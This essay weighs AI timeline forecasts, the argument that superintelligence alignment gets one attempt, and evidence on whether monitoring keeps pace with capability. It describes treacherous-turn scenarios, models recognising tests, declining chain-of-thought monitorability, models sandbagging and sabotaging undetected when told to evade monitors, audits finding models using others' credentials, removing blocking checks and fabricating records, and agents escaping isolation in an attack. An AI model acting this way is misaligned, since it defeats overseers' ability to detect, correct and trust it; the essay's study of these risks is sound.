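*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives the best recent argument that AI is much less capable than the popular graphs suggest. Naam uses data on the tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google actually give their agents. He calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks that would take about nine. The OpenAI figure already includes a generous adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

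Part of this gap was already known. METR measures how long tasks take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. That would leave a further factor of about three or four. The natural explanation is that real tasks are messier than test tasks, with unclear goals, odd software and no automatic check at the end.

A gap of this size would not add much time by itself. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real tasks also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach any given length about 18 months later than the benchmarks suggest. Naam's more important claim is that horizons on real tasks are growing more slowly than that. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the main forecasts imply, so the gap is widening.

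OpenAI's own figures look quite different at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of tasks that take two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. At a 23% success rate, then, task length more than doubled in seven months. Agents seem to be improving faster at sometimes finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones. In METR's curve, h has risen and s has fallen.

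Which of these matters more depends on how easily the result can be checked. If a test can identify a good answer, a company can run four attempts at a task with a 35% success rate, and at least one will succeed 82% of the time if the attempts are independent. Much of the work of making a program faster can be tested this way. When nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, as with a proposal for next year's research, a 35% success rate may be worse than useless. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed what they ask agents to do as the agents improved. If they now give agents harder problems, the figures understate progress.

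Naam's objection therefore seems strong against the view that a machine with a benchmark horizon of a week can replace a researcher for a week. It is weaker as evidence that full automation is far off, because four months of data from one company cannot establish a long-run growth rate. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. But if Imas and Garicano are right, progress would slow when the spending does.

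### From forecasts to time left

The shortest forecasts put the decisive period in 2027. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, described AI agents taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later pushed his forecast back somewhat. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he said in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a less extreme extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, based on Anthropic's data on how much of the company's research is led by its AI model, Claude. On this extrapolation, Claude would lead the company's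 research by the middle of 2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year.

How accurate *AI 2027* has been so far depends on what one measures. Mowshowitz observes that the pace of research doubled several months earlier than in the scenario. Naam observes that the scenario's agents should by now be completing tasks that take people months, more than a hundred times longer than the tasks he finds AI completing in real research work. Both can be right, because a company can speed up a great deal by using many unreliable assistants under human direction. But the scenario's later steps require AI to direct the work as well.

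People who expected slower progress have also made mistakes. Besides Cotra's forecast of time horizons, Mowshowitz notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These errors are a reason to take short forecasts seriously, but not to accept the shortest. Mother Jones reports that even most people in the AI safety community think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI system that can advance AI research, but this is only a company's goal, and even full automation of research could fall well short of a system that nobody can stop.

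AI researchers as a group have given much later dates, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey, their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to do every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so a change of wording moved the date by 69 years. The earlier date would leave two decades for research, but answers this inconsistent are little reason to rely on it.

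Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the change to take decades, but for a different reason. In "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that adopting a method takes far longer than inventing it, because organisations have to change how they work and people are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform factories. The commentator Richard Hanania, who agrees with them that AI is a normal technology, explains in "The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think" that people who hold this view prefer market indicators to capability graphs and the opinions of industry insiders.

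The argument from slow adoption is a good one for the economy as a whole, but it is less reassuring about the deadline. The loop of AI improving AI that could produce a superintelligence runs inside a few companies, which adopt their own AI at once. It could be too late to stop a system before most hospitals and law firms had worked out how to use its predecessors. Slow adoption would still limit how much power people had given such a system, but it would not limit how much the system could seize.

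None of these forecasts is reliable enough to plan around on its own, and planning around a middle date would also be a mistake. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that the deadline falls within two years, a 25% chance that it falls in two to five years, and a 50% chance that it falls later. A five-year research programme would have a 50% chance of finishing in time, and a two-year programme would have a 75% chance. Lifland's view that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development is therefore worrying even for people who think *AI 2027* is probably wrong. To dismiss that worry, they would need to be confident that it is wrong and that the decades-long forecasts apply to what happens inside AI companies as well as outside them.

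## Whether mistakes can be corrected as they appear

Engineers made most technologies safe by building something, finding out how it failed, and fixing the next version, not by finishing a research programme before a deadline. Yann LeCun expects AI to become safe in the same way. In a 2024 post on X, he compared calls to work out urgently how to control superintelligence to a demand in 1925 for a way to control jets that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans. Nobody could have made those jets safe before the turbojet existed. People now fly halfway around the world very safely, which LeCun credits to decades of careful engineering and gradual refinement.

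Aircraft could be made safer by learning from crashes because each crash left other people alive to investigate it. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a failed superintelligence would kill everyone, including the colleagues who might have carried on the work. Whether AI can be made safer in the same way therefore depends on whether people survive the failures they need to learn from.

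### The point of no return

An AI system is below the point of no return if people could still stop it, find the fault and fix it after all its safeguards failed at once and it tried to take control.

The level depends on a system's surroundings as well as its abilities. Better security raises it, and giving AI systems more access to money, weapons or infrastructure lowers it. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability*, one commenter places much of his hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If people could see early enough that a system was starting to go wrong, they could recover from a failure that would otherwise have been fatal.

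The point isn't a sharp line either, because systems that each seem safely below it can pose a large risk together. If thirty systems each had a 2% chance of winning and made independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 45% of the time.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar boundary between "before" and "after". Before, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and after, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. An AI might gain one of these abilities before the other. A system that had spread copies of itself where nobody could delete them might be impossible to repair long before it could defeat humanity. On the definition used here, that system would already be past the point of no return, even if people could still limit the damage.

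Running out of attempts is different from running out of time. Another commenter on the essay illustrates this with an asteroid heading for Earth. If people can send rockets to deflect it, they may be able to watch the first one miss and launch another before the asteroid arrives. But if they build a shield close to Earth, they find out whether it works only when the asteroid hits it, however early they finish building. Extra years would help with a superintelligence too, but they would not by themselves provide a second attempt.

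### The one-attempt argument

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes most of the danger to having only one attempt. In steps, the argument is:

1. Below the point of no return, a misaligned system cannot win, so people survive its failures and can learn from them.
2. Above that point, a misaligned system can win.
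3. People can therefore safely test their safeguards only on systems below it.
4. Crossing the point changes the conditions that those tests relied on.
5. So the first full test of the safeguards is one whose failure nobody can repair.

The third step rules out the usual way of training a model. Developers can't let a dangerous system act, check whether it killed its operators, and adjust the weights if it did. They have to train it while it is weak and hope that it still behaves well once it is powerful.

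The fourth step explains why it might not last. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked, including taking over. The online supplement to the book, which a commenter reproduces under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to choosing a dictator. You could make your colleague Bob the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat Bob up, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

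Yudkowsky adds that some problems may appear only in very capable systems, or return after an early fix seemed to have removed them. Deception is his main example. If it appears about as early as the typical alignment problem, roughly half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first arise after systems have started to deceive their developers. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), finds this misleading because researchers can study deception in advance. The later problems hardly matter unless researchers solve deception, and if they do, they can see those problems and work on them.

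The five steps are hard to fault. If developers keep building more capable systems, one system will be the first past the point of no return, and people can't rehearse with it beforehand. Christiano accepts this. But a first attempt can succeed, and the argument doesn't establish how likely it is to fail. Yudkowsky himself thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future containing the simple methods that work. He claims they won't find those methods in time without being able to retry.

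### Engineering without a second chance

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) develops the comparison with other kinds of engineering. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had expected that something would need fixing, so they built it to receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact.

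Viking 1's engineers could correct mistakes until one mistake destroyed their means of doing so. AI developers can also correct mistakes, for example by shutting a model down or retraining it, but a misaligned system that was capable enough might disable these methods on purpose.

In 1993, NASA lost another probe, the $813 million Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes over eleven months, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier missions, but no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness.

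Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, fortifications that France began in 1929 based on the lessons of the First World War. French commanders expected an invading army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, giving them time to send troops there. In 1940 Germany got through quickly enough to defeat France. France had only one chance to avoid conquest, even though its soldiers had many chances to fight German soldiers. In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, a shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but its founders can't restart the company once the money is gone.

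A commenter on the essay explains all three failures by comparing how fast something goes off course with how fast people can correct it. Viking 1's engineers lost their only way to make corrections. Nobody could see the vapour building up in Mars Observer. The French overestimated how long the invasion would take and how quickly they could respond. A superintelligence could make correction harder by acting faster than people, interfering with their controls and hiding what it was doing.

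These examples show that careful people can fail at something they get to try only once, but not how hard alignment is. Viking 1 had landed on NASA's first attempt at a Mars landing. Another commenter observes that Germany also had only one chance in 1940, and that its plan worked. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that engineers sometimes get things right the first time when they have reliable tools and strong theories. They think AI researchers have neither, so their pessimism rests on how poorly people understand AI as well as on the lack of a second attempt.

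Yudkowsky uses the Chernobyl nuclear reactor to show that even a design with a proper theory behind it and years of successful operation can explode. But one commenter reports that at least two people had worked out in classified documents how this type of reactor could explode in the circumstances in which it later did. According to the commenter, the authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive and relied instead on a rule in the manual, but the control room did not display the number that operators needed to follow it. If this account is right, theory can sometimes identify a fatal failure before it happens, but someone still has to pay for the fix.

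### A system that behaves well while it is weak

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a thought experiment in which learning from failure leads people to a dangerous conclusion. AI systems spread through the economy and cause occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing or a military drone firing on civilians. Investigators find that the systems misjudged the situation, and that smarter versions make fewer such errors. After years of this, people come to believe that smarter AI is safer.

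In a scenario Bostrom called the treacherous turn, developers build a system much more capable than earlier ones and test it in a closed environment. It cooperates, so they release it. But the system has a harmful goal and cooperated only because people would have shut it down otherwise. Once it is strong enough to win, it attacks without warning.

This could happen without any change in the system's goal. With the probabilities used earlier, a system would cooperate until its chance of successfully resisting correction rose above 25%, so good behaviour while it is weaker is no evidence about what it will do later.

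The system has to be patient, though, and that may be a bad strategy because developers replace their models often and the next model may have different goals. Suppose this lowers the system's chance of achieving its goal by cooperating to 15%, from 30%. The system then does better by resisting whenever its chance of success is above about 6%. It might therefore make an attempt that would probably fail, which would give people a warning.

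A safety researcher arguing with the book's defenders in the comments on *A non-review* considers it logically possible but very unlikely that the treacherous turn would happen after many generations of models. He argues that an early model would have to care about taking over, see later models as being on its side, and wait for one of them to act. All these models would also have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Sam Marks, in a comment quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, similarly suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it.

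These objections make a perfectly hidden plan less likely, especially one that starts with today's models. They are weaker if a model's successors inherit its goals, because the model then loses little by waiting. They also offer little reassurance if the harmful goal first develops in a system that is already very capable.

### The case for learning along the way

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often slides from saying that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt to saying that they can't learn anything from failures before it. Christiano agrees with the first claim and rejects the second. *AGI Ruin* says that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, so Yudkowsky's considered view seems to be that they won't learn enough. One of his defenders compares this to asking whether a couple will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, which can't be answered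 by explaining that selling paintings brings in money.

Christiano gives reasons to think people could learn a lot. Researchers can already create small-scale versions of alignment failures and study them. Developers can also keep training systems as capability gradually rises, so they don't need a safeguard that carries over directly from weak systems to superintelligent ones. He finds animal breeding a better analogy for AI training than natural selection. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human ability, and that the method might fail only far beyond that range.

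Christiano concedes that a company can sell useful AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures may not force it to solve the problem before it is too late. An airline whose planes keep crashing will lose its customers, but customers may be happy with an AI system that would betray them if it were more powerful. He concludes that having one critical attempt makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not for science.

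*More Was Possible* (2025), Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that their "one shot" claim relies on a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability. The book spends only two sentences of its introduction on this jump and doesn't defend it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, Collier thinks people will have more than one chance. She points to "Sydney", Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist to leave his wife in 2023. Two years later, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week, and such openly hostile behaviour was extremely rare. But she agrees that the techniques that fixed it may not work on much more capable systems.

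Yudkowsky replied to an early version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a jump. He is right about the five steps, because even continuous progress reaches a stage where people can no longer repair failures. Mars Observer travelled smoothly to Mars, and the German army crossed the border one battalion at a time. But Collier's objection does hold against the book's near-certainty of extinction. Gradual progress lets people test their safeguards on systems very similar to the first one whose failures they can't repair, which gives the safeguards a better chance of working.

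Amodei thinks studying AI models has become much more productive. In his view, slowing down in 2023 made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

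The claim is plausible, because researchers can now observe misbehaviour that used to be hypothetical. But if the models of 2023 were too primitive for researchers to learn much about those of 2026, the same may be true of today's models and a superintelligence. Amodei could answer that the abilities that matter are acting independently and deceiving people, and that models now have both. He may also understate how useful the older models were. Christiano and his colleagues used far weaker systems in their 2017 paper on training with human ratings, and companies still use versions of that method.

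### How much one generation shows about the next

Both sides agree that people can learn from today's systems, and most of them agree that a future system could be impossible to fix. They disagree about how much people can infer about the next generation of models from a safeguard that worked on the last one. One commenter on *A non-review* observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, but the Mars Observer spacecraft shows that what engineers learn on Earth does not always carry over to space.

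The safety researcher in that discussion expects models to take on responsibility gradually, moving from the short coding tasks they started with to the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager. If their alignment is getting worse, he expects to see increasingly large failures long before one could kill everyone. If disaster still happens, he says, people will have missed many chances to prevent it.

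A simple calculation supports some of his optimism. Suppose a safeguard that works on one generation has a 99% chance of working on the next, and developers build forty more generations, with the point of no return after the twentieth. People can repair any failure in the first twenty. The chance of at least one failure in the last twenty is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If developers made all forty steps at once, the safeguard would have to survive all the changes together, and the chance of failure would be about 33%. Small steps therefore help, but every generation after the twentieth is another attempt that has to succeed. If repairing the early failures taught researchers enough to raise the safeguard's chance of surviving each step from 99% to 99.9%, the risk would fall from 18% to 2%. In this example, what people learn from repairs matters more than the size of the steps.

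Researchers may not know how much they have learned from a safeguard's past successes. A safeguard with only an 86% chance of surviving each generation would still get through twenty generations about 5% of the time, so a perfect record over twenty can't establish that it is 99% reliable. Researchers can learn more by finding out why a safeguard works than by just counting successes. More time with systems near human level would help them do this. A commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* thinks a three-year period with such systems would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

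If AI capability jumps, as it did when Go programs overtook professional players, safeguards must handle much more change at once. *AGI Ruin* warns that after a fast gain, many of the conditions that alignment relied on could break at about the same time. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes an intermediate possibility, in which AI improves gradually and predictably until it can do research on its own, then jumps to superintelligence. People would have years of experience with weaker systems but still face a large jump when the danger was greatest.

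The safety researcher doubts that an alignment technique could work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, as happens in the book's story about Sable. Another commenter answers that techniques often work at small scale and fail at a larger one. For example, a model can look fine after light training but exploit a flawed score after heavier training, which is known as reward hacking. The researcher agrees that things can get worse with scale but expects people to notice. That is a good answer below the point of no return, where noticing is enough. The one-attempt argument is strongest if a large increase in scale crosses that point, because people may then notice only when they can no longer do anything about it.

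So far, capability has grown quickly but fairly steadily, which favours Collier and Christiano. But steady growth can still mean large steps between tests if developers test rarely or if AI speeds up research. Developers partly control the size of these steps, because they choose how much more capable to make each new model before they stop to study it.

Small steps are much less useful if a model can recognise tests and behaves well only during them. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned. Suppose also that an aligned model always passes a certain test, while a misaligned one that doesn't recognise the test passes 10% of the time. If a misaligned model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If it recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19%. If it always recognises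 tests, the chance stays at 20% however many the model passes.

Fixing the failures that tests reveal can also make the remaining ones harder to find. *AGI Ruin* warns that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. A low failure rate after such training could mean that the model has become safer or better at passing the tests.

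More realistic tests help with this, but they don't fully deal with Bostrom's thought experiment. A system that can't tell whether it is being tested may still know that it would lose a fight with humanity. To find out what it would do if it could win, researchers would have to convince it that it could, or understand its internal workings well enough to predict its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that both are possible in principle, but object that both depend on a theory of how the system thinks, which people can't fully test until the system has a real opportunity to win. Researchers can test parts of the theory sooner, for example by training a model to have a hidden harmful goal and checking whether their methods reveal it. A method that repeatedly found such goals in increasingly capable models would be good evidence for Christiano's side, though a goal that researchers plant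 may be easier to find than one that training produces by accident.

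## Whether safeguards are keeping pace with capability

Safeguards keep pace with capability if they are always adequate for the most capable systems in use, including those that only a company's own staff use. For example, a method for finding hidden goals has to work on the models that companies run today, and then on the next ones.

Suppose capability had a numbered scale. Safeguards are adequate up to level 10 and the best system in use is at level 8. Safeguards improve by 2 levels a year and capability by 3. After t years, the margin is

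(10 + 2t) − (8 + 3t) = 2 − t

The margin is gone in two years, when the best system reaches level 14 and safeguards are adequate only up to that level. A year later the best system is at 17 and safeguards are adequate only up to 16. Safeguards improve every year and are adequate for the first two, so neither steady progress on safety nor a lack of disasters shows that they are keeping pace.

Different dangers need different safeguards, and the weakest safeguard limits overall safety. If developers can prevent criminals from misusing models up to level 12 on a scale of capability, but can monitor the models' own conduct only up to level 9, the models are safe only up to level 9. A safeguard can also become less effective even if nobody changes it, because it may depend on a weakness in current models that later ones don't have.

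### Why no common scale exists

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is about the next token. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of his figures, which are logarithms of perplexity on OpenAI's main evaluation set. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began answering long-standing questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

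He also lists the measure's weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. Companies use different evaluation data, so their scores aren't comparable yet. Written reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that floor, a small drop in perplexity would mean a larger gain in ability, so a drop of 0.08 could matter much more now than it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, seems right to call perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

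Even a perfect capability scale couldn't show whether safeguards are keeping pace unless safeguards could be measured against it. Showing that they are adequate up to 0.68 on that scale would require evidence about models that nobody has built. Pachocki proposes that companies avoid this problem by agreeing on a limit and not crossing it until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone. For now, there are only separate measurements, and most of them show whether something is rising or falling, but not its level.

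| What is measured | Recent direction | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour in ordinary tasks | Better | OpenAI and Anthropic, on their own models |
| Monitorability | Worse | OpenAI, on its own models, and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Evaluation awareness | Worse | OpenAI, on its own models |
| Time experts need to defeat misuse safeguards | Better | The AI Security Institute |
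| Reading models' internal states | Better, but with no regular measurement | Mostly the companies |

### Models that behave better and are harder to monitor

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for its programming agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had made a similar claim in November 2025, when it called Claude Opus 4.5 its best-aligned model so far.

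The companies measured these results themselves, on tasks they chose and by their own standard of what counts as serious. They are probably right that the rate of violations per task is falling, because customers and staff would notice if agents were getting much worse. But a lower rate per task doesn't mean fewer violations in total. The amount of work that OpenAI's agents do for each researcher has grown about elevenfold. If the rate of violations halved during that much growth, each researcher's agents would still commit more than five times as many as before.

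Companies therefore also need to catch the violations that remain. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. At present the best evidence is often the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

The case for reading a model's reasoning is that if training rewards only the result and never the reasoning, the model gains nothing directly by hiding a bad plan there. OpenAI has tried to train this way since its first reasoning model. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that the company hid the reasoning from users mainly so that nobody would later feel pressure to train it to look nice.

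*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures how well a second model can monitor a model's reasoning. In one type of test, the researchers change something about a task, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. The score is the share of cases with an effect that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without one that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero.

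OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported fairly encouraging results. Most models were easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and reinforcement learning had not noticeably made them harder to monitor. A developer could also replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which would be about as capable and easier to monitor but would cost more to run.

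OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, brought more good news, because a model with little control over its reasoning would find it hard to hide a plot from anyone reading it. The researchers told models to shape their reasoning, for example by answering a genetics question without ever writing "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. GPT-5.2 wrote "Oops" after using a forbidden word, then used it four more times.

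Six months later, OpenAI had measured success rates of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra on this kind of control, according to the trade site Forkast. These tests used much shorter passages of reasoning, so the 60.9% shouldn't be compared with the 0.3% from March. But Sol and Astra can be compared with each other, and the rate nearly quadrupled in one generation. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

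Astra did this because testers asked it to, and nobody has shown that it would do it unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, the reassuring result from March depended on a weakness that was less severe in the next models.

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Only the first reason is mainly about how companies use their models. The other two look like ordinary progress in capability, so there is little reason to expect them to stop.

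OpenAI's evidence is stronger because the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, has found the same trend. AISI warned in May that monitoring was likely to get harder, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reported that this was happening. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they had anticipated. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman had conceded in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable.

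Better alignment can make up for worse monitoring, but only up to a point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol breaks a rule in 2 of every 1,000 tasks and monitors miss 10% of the violations, leaving 0.2 undetected per 1,000 tasks. If Astra breaks rules half as often but monitors miss 30% of its violations, 0.3 go undetected. Halving the violation rate reduces undetected violations only if the monitors' miss rate stays below twice its earlier level.

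The decline also casts some doubt on the improvement in behaviour. If the monitors in OpenAI's simulation relied partly on written reasoning, a model that writes down less incriminating material would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better. This could explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra.

Losing readable reasoning would also make incidents harder to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt led the nonprofit Redwood Research's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes him as writing that a lack of transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

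### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, begins, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." One obstacle to measuring it is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's experience, each generation of models is better at recognizing tests. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may therefore look fake to the next. Models notice made-up data, tools that give inconsistent answers, and obstacles that look designed to tempt them.

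In a study published on 3 November, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured how often six models wrote that they were being evaluated, both in a test of whether a model respects warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of real Codex use. The models did so in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test and 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

All six models respected warnings less often in the test than outside it, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. It happened apparently because the models were guessing what the test was for. Those that guessed correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they were being tested on resisting malicious instructions, where a planted warning might be a trick to ignore.

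This is mildly reassuring about these six models, which evidently were not feigning obedience, but it is bad news for testing. Test results now depend partly on what a model guesses the examiner wants, and more capable models will guess correctly more often. The gap could then close, or reverse, without any change in how models behave in real use. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Their count also includes only the models that wrote down their suspicions, so it will become less reliable if models write down less.

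Besides using fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and in use, and gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. These audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking them, and fabricated records without telling the user. An auditor that searches for failures is harder to anticipate than a fixed test. But Pachocki expects current auditing methods to degrade further, and models to get better at telling when they are being tested or trained.

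Tests of capability also become obsolete. OpenAI's models cracked a simulated network the first time the AI Security Institute used it, after the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### Misuse safeguards and reading models from the inside

The clearest improvement is in safeguards against people using a model to do harm. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat the later model's. These figures come from outside the companies that develop the models.

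The results also show that safeguards still need much improvement. The institute had defeated the safeguards of every system it tested, and seven hours of expert work is not much for a determined group. Nor are the results much evidence about misalignment, because a safeguard that makes a model refuse criminals does not stop a model that sets out to do harm on its own.

Many researchers hope to detect misalignment by reading a model's internal activity directly, which would still work if the model stopped writing its reasoning down. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and some used tools that pick out concepts in the model's internal activity. The team that failed had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals. The exercise was a success, but the objective was planted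 and the model was far weaker than today's.

Companies have since deployed simpler versions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's system of October 2026. The system first uses probes, small programs that look for known patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine the model's reasoning and actions, and refer cases to people if necessary. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

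Thirty hours is plenty of time to shut something down, so this is a good result. But OpenAI built the system after the attack and knew what it was looking for. Its monitors also flagged a new escape within 15 minutes during a training run in September, and this is better evidence because nobody had planned the escape. There are no figures showing how the share of problems such tools catch changes from one model to the next. Progress in reading models' internal states is encouraging, but without those figures it can't be compared with progress in capability.

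### How outsiders judge the companies

*The International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February and written by more than 100 experts chaired by Bengio, found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. It also found that testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use. Both findings predate Astra by seven months, and the later measurements support them.

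The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies instead of safeguards. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas from public documents and a company questionnaire. Eight outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or slightly lower. For existential safety, which covers plans to control AI at or above human level, no company scored above a D.

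A grade like this depends on how strict the examiners are. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Stuart Russell, one of the eight examiners, signed its petition. Companies also get credit for publishing plans that may not work, and the index can miss good unpublished work. It is better evidence of differences between companies than of how safe any of them is. But a company with a convincing plan for superintelligence would have every reason to show it to the panel, and no company presented a plan that earned a C or higher.

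The AI Security Institute, which works closely with the companies and has no such campaign, reached a similar conclusion about the methods. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter that the British prime minister read from on 30 November. The institute found "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It believed that, on the current course, AI's capability could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it, but said it was highly uncertain.

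Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist until 2026, explained the reasoning to Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June. The leading companies all plan to combine training for good character, AI systems that help people supervise other AI systems, and close monitoring. Irving thinks this could work, but all the evidence for it comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. He expects a significant change once models become better than the people supervising them.

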